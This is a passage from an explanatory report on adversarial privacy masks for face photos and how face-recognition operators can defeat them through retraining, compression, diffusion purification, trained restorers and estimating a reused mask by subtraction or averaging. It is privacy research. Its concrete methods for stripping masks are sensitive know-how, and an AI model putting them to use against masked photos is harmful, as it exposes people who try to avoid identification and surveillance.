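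No published experiment seems to follow one set of upload masks as face models improve. The ImageNet test comes closest because it added the noise to the photos that the models had to classify. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, the strongest mask protected fewer photos on newer face models than on older ones. But that mask dates from 2026, so the difference shows that the newer models are harder to fool, not that old masks become less effective over time.

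There is also evidence from noise meant to stop an image generator from learning someone's face. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) tested noise made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on two other versions of that generator. A lower score on the paper's FSS measure means better protection. An existing method called ACE lowered the score from 0.454 to 0.313 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. On SDXL, the score was 0.662 without protection and 0.701 with ACE, so ACE no longer helped. The other existing methods also failed on SDXL, but the paper's own method, PDM, still gave some protection.

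### Training against upload masks

Ulixes still worked when Cilloni and colleagues trained classifiers on both clean and masked photos, but they trained only the classifiers that sort FaceNet's embeddings, not FaceNet itself. Without a target face, Ulixes moves each photo's embedding in a different direction, so the embeddings of 15 masked photos may be little help in predicting the next one. An operator who retrains the embedding model can change the next photo's embedding.

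Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ErasableMask*, tested masks against retrained embedding models. They trained ArcFace and CosFace models further on adversarial examples, and both stayed above 99% accuracy on LFW. A mask succeeded if it made a photo match another person. Ordinary PGD noise with a budget of 4/255 succeeded 65.5% of the time against the original ArcFace model and 5.5% against the retrained one. Against CosFace, its success rate fell from 64.5% to 3.6%.

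The protection rate could be higher than these figures, because a photo that doesn't match the chosen stranger may not match the user either. But the retraining evidently removed most of the noise's effect.

### Compression, resizing and filtering

An operator may weaken a mask without meaning to, because websites routinely compress and shrink photos. Shen and colleagues compared PGD, which adds faint noise, with ErasableMask, which uses a generator to change visible features of a face. The table shows how often each made a photo match the chosen stranger.

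| Processing | PGD, ArcFace | PGD, CosFace | ErasableMask, ArcFace | ErasableMask, CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 64.5% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 24.5% | 10.9% | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| Shrinking to half size | 26.4% | 9.1% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Random noise | 41.8% | 29.1% | 88.2% | 89.3% |
| Median filter | 29.1% | 9.1% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| Rotation by up to 30 degrees | 10.9% | 5.5% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
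| Cropping to the centre | 21.8% | 8.2% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The PGD noise was faint and was computed without accounting for any of these steps. Shen and colleagues trained ErasableMask's generator with compression, resizing and random noise, so it learned to make changes that survive them. Those changes also resisted filtering and cropping, which were not part of the training.

The same precaution can help noise masks. Chow and colleagues included cropping and resizing when they computed Chameleon's masks, and found that JPEG compression, blurring and median filtering had little effect on protection. They masked the reference photos, but the result should also be relevant to upload masks, since either photo in a comparison can carry the noise. In their work on Ulixes, Cilloni and colleagues discuss small shifts and added noise but rely on earlier results for Fawkes.

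### Purification with generative models

An operator can try to rebuild the clean photo from the masked one, which is called purification. A common approach uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that has learned to remove random noise step by step. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) describes how an operator adds random noise to the masked photo over several steps, then runs the diffusion model to remove that noise. The result resembles a clean photo, with most of the mask gone.

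Suppose the mask changes a pixel value by 8 and the operator adds random noise with a typical size of 40. The diffusion model can hardly distinguish the mask from the random noise, so it tends to remove both. Too little random noise would leave the mask in place, while too much would also hide details of the face, and the model would replace them with another person's.

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the reversible mask ARFP, tested three restoration methods on LFW. DiffPure uses a diffusion model. CycleGAN learns from separate collections of masked and clean photos to turn masked photos into clean-looking ones. BINN learns from pairs of clean and masked copies, which an operator can produce by running a public masking tool on its own photos. The table shows the protection rates after restoration.

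| Mask | DiffPure | CycleGAN | BINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | 23.1% | 18.4% | 10.1% |
| Chameleon | 70.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| ARFP | 93.4% | 86.5% | 91.2% |

Learning from pairs was the most effective approach against Fawkes and Chameleon. The comparison lacks a baseline of clean photos put through the same restoration. A restoration method that damages faces would raise the protection rate for all photos, masked or not. With BINN, this effect is probably small, because recognition succeeded for about 90% of the photos that had carried Fawkes masks.

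Research on related kinds of protection also favours the operator. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, a protection method called PDM resisted light processing such as JPEG better than older methods. But regenerating the photo with a large image model removed most of the protection from every method, including PDM, and a technique called noisy upscaling defeated all of them.

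*Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) studies noise meant to prevent face editing. Its purification method, which needs no training, weakens the noise with ordinary image transformations and then restores detail with super-resolution, which enlarges and sharpens a photo. Super-resolution alone often left some noise behind and added flaws to the face. An operator who only wants to identify the person could probably skip super-resolution, since nobody has to look at the purified photo.

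### Estimating and subtracting a reused mask

The operator can also try to remove a person-specific mask, because the same noise appears in many photos. With Chameleon, anyone who has the mask can remove it.

Chow and colleagues argue that an operator can't recreate the correct mask by running Chameleon, because that would require the same clean photos and the same random starting values. This rules out an exact copy, but a second mask computed for the same person from other photos might be close enough to restore recognition. They didn't report whether it would.

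The operator may not need to run Chameleon. If it has the original of one masked photo, it can subtract the original from the posted version to get the mask. For example, if a pixel's value is 120 in the original and 111 in the posted version, the mask lowers it by 9. The operator can then resize the mask to fit each face in the user's other photos and remove it.

Without an original, the operator could try averaging. If the aligned photos are x₁ to xₙ and each carries the same added mask δ, their average is

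(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ + δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ + δ.

Because the mask stays the same from photo to photo, the operator can estimate it by averaging many masked photos and subtracting the average of old clean ones. Suppose a pixel value typically varies by 40 levels between photos and the mask raises it by 8. The average of 100 independent masked photos would have an error of about 4 levels. The average of 100 clean photos would have a similar error, so the difference between the two averages would have an error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 levels. If the errors follow a bell curve, the operator would guess the direction of the mask's change correctly at about 92% of pixel values.

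This attack would be harder with real photos. Changes in age or lighting between the clean and masked photos would add errors, and a turned head would put the mask over different parts of the face. Frames from one video are also too alike to count as independent photos. Neither Chow and colleagues nor Zhong and Deng tested this attack.

Zhong and Deng tested the simpler leak described earlier, in which the operator has a named photo with the user's OPOM mask. Top-1 protection for other photos with that mask ranged from 9% to 25% across all their surrogate and target models. Using several masks per person helped, but with ten masks, protection against clean references varied by 7 to 10 percentage points around its average, probably because some masks were weaker than others.

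### Reversible masks that resist restoration

ARFP and ErasableMask let a trusted party recover the photo while trying to keep everyone else from doing so. In ARFP, the user has a secret key of 256 bits. The generator that makes the mask multiplies and shifts its internal values by amounts that depend on the key:

new value = γ · old value + β.

If a key gives γ = 1.5 and β = −1, an internal value of 2 stays 2. If another key gives γ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, the same value becomes 1.3. The same photo therefore gets different noise under different keys.

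Zhang and colleagues alternated between training one network to restore masked photos without the key and training the generator to make noise that this network couldn't undo. They trained a third network to restore the photos with the key.

Most of ARFP's resistance to restoration comes from training against a restorer. The full method still protected 91.2% of photos after BINN restoration. Without that training, ARFP protected 93.8% of photos before any restoration but only 24.5% after BINN. The version without a key protected 41.2% after BINN. A restored photo had an SSIM of 0.94 with the correct key and 0.38 when a single bit of the key was wrong.

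ARFP also hides a random 64-bit number in each photo to reveal tampering. A decoder misread 1.2% of the bits in untouched photos and 4.5% after JPEG compression. After BINN, DiffPure or splicing in part of another picture, it misread about half, no better than guessing. A user who finds an altered copy online could detect the change, but this wouldn't stop the operator from identifying anyone.

ARFP's training can prepare it for restorers like the one it trained against, but an operator can build a different one after the user has posted the photos. Zhang and colleagues assume that the operator doesn't know the generator's internal weights, but these would be hard to keep secret if every user had a copy. They also didn't test a face model retrained on ARFP photos.

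Zhang and colleagues support their design with an argument from information theory. The less a masked photo reveals about the clean photo's embedding, the larger the minimum error in estimating that embedding. They present this as an interpretation, not a security guarantee. A faint mask can hide only so much, because friends should still recognise the person in the photo. The photo therefore has to contain enough information to identify the user, and a future model may learn to use it.

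ErasableMask has no separate key for each user. Shen and colleagues assume that a fully honest authority, such as the platform's manager, holds a single network that can remove the changes from everyone's photos. If that network leaked, all those photos would be at risk. An operator with a copy of the generator could also mask clean photos and train its own restorer on the resulting pairs.

The reported success rates for removing ErasableMask's changes are between 88% and almost 100%. But a removal counts as successful if the restored photo no longer matches the chosen stranger, which doesn't prove that it matches the user again. Removal also depends on an intact photo, and the success rate was only 5% to 44% after cropping to the centre.

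Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that if a trusted party can reverse a change, an operator can try to reverse it too. Users of a reversible mask therefore have to trust whoever stores the key or the restorer.

### How users might respond

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that secret randomness for each user might keep an operator from defeating masks by retraining. The operator trains its model to resist masks by running the public tool on other people's photos. If every user's noise followed a different secret pattern, resistance to one person's mask might not carry over to another's. The researchers found no existing tool that did this and called designing one an open problem.

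ARFP's keys are a step toward secret randomness, but its tests cover restoration, not retraining of the face model. Chameleon also uses random starting values, but BINN still removed most of its protection. Secret randomness wouldn't stop an operator who waits, because a later model might ignore faint noise whatever its pattern.

Users can also compute new masks for new photos. The mixed Fawkes test shows that this fails for poisoning when the older photos no longer protect the user. For upload masks, Zhong and Deng found that varied masks help when the operator has masked references, but the models in their tests did not change. Nobody seems to have tested whether a user who regularly updates the surrogates can keep new uploads safe while the operator updates its models.

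People who mask their photos may also hope that adapting will be impractical for the operator. Of the possible drawbacks, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested only the loss of accuracy, which they nearly eliminated by combining two models. Their retraining processed only 16,000 photos, counting repeats, a tiny fraction of what training a face model from scratch requires.

Purification could take more computing time. If it took one second per photo on a graphics card, purifying 70 billion photos would take a single card about 2,200 years, or 1,000 cards a little over two years. But the operator could run a detector first and purify only the photos it flagged. If one photo in 1,000 carried a mask and the detector performed as it did in the test, it would flag about 0.3% of the collection, which 1,000 cards could purify in less than three days. Purifying one uploaded photo to identify the person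 in it would take one second.
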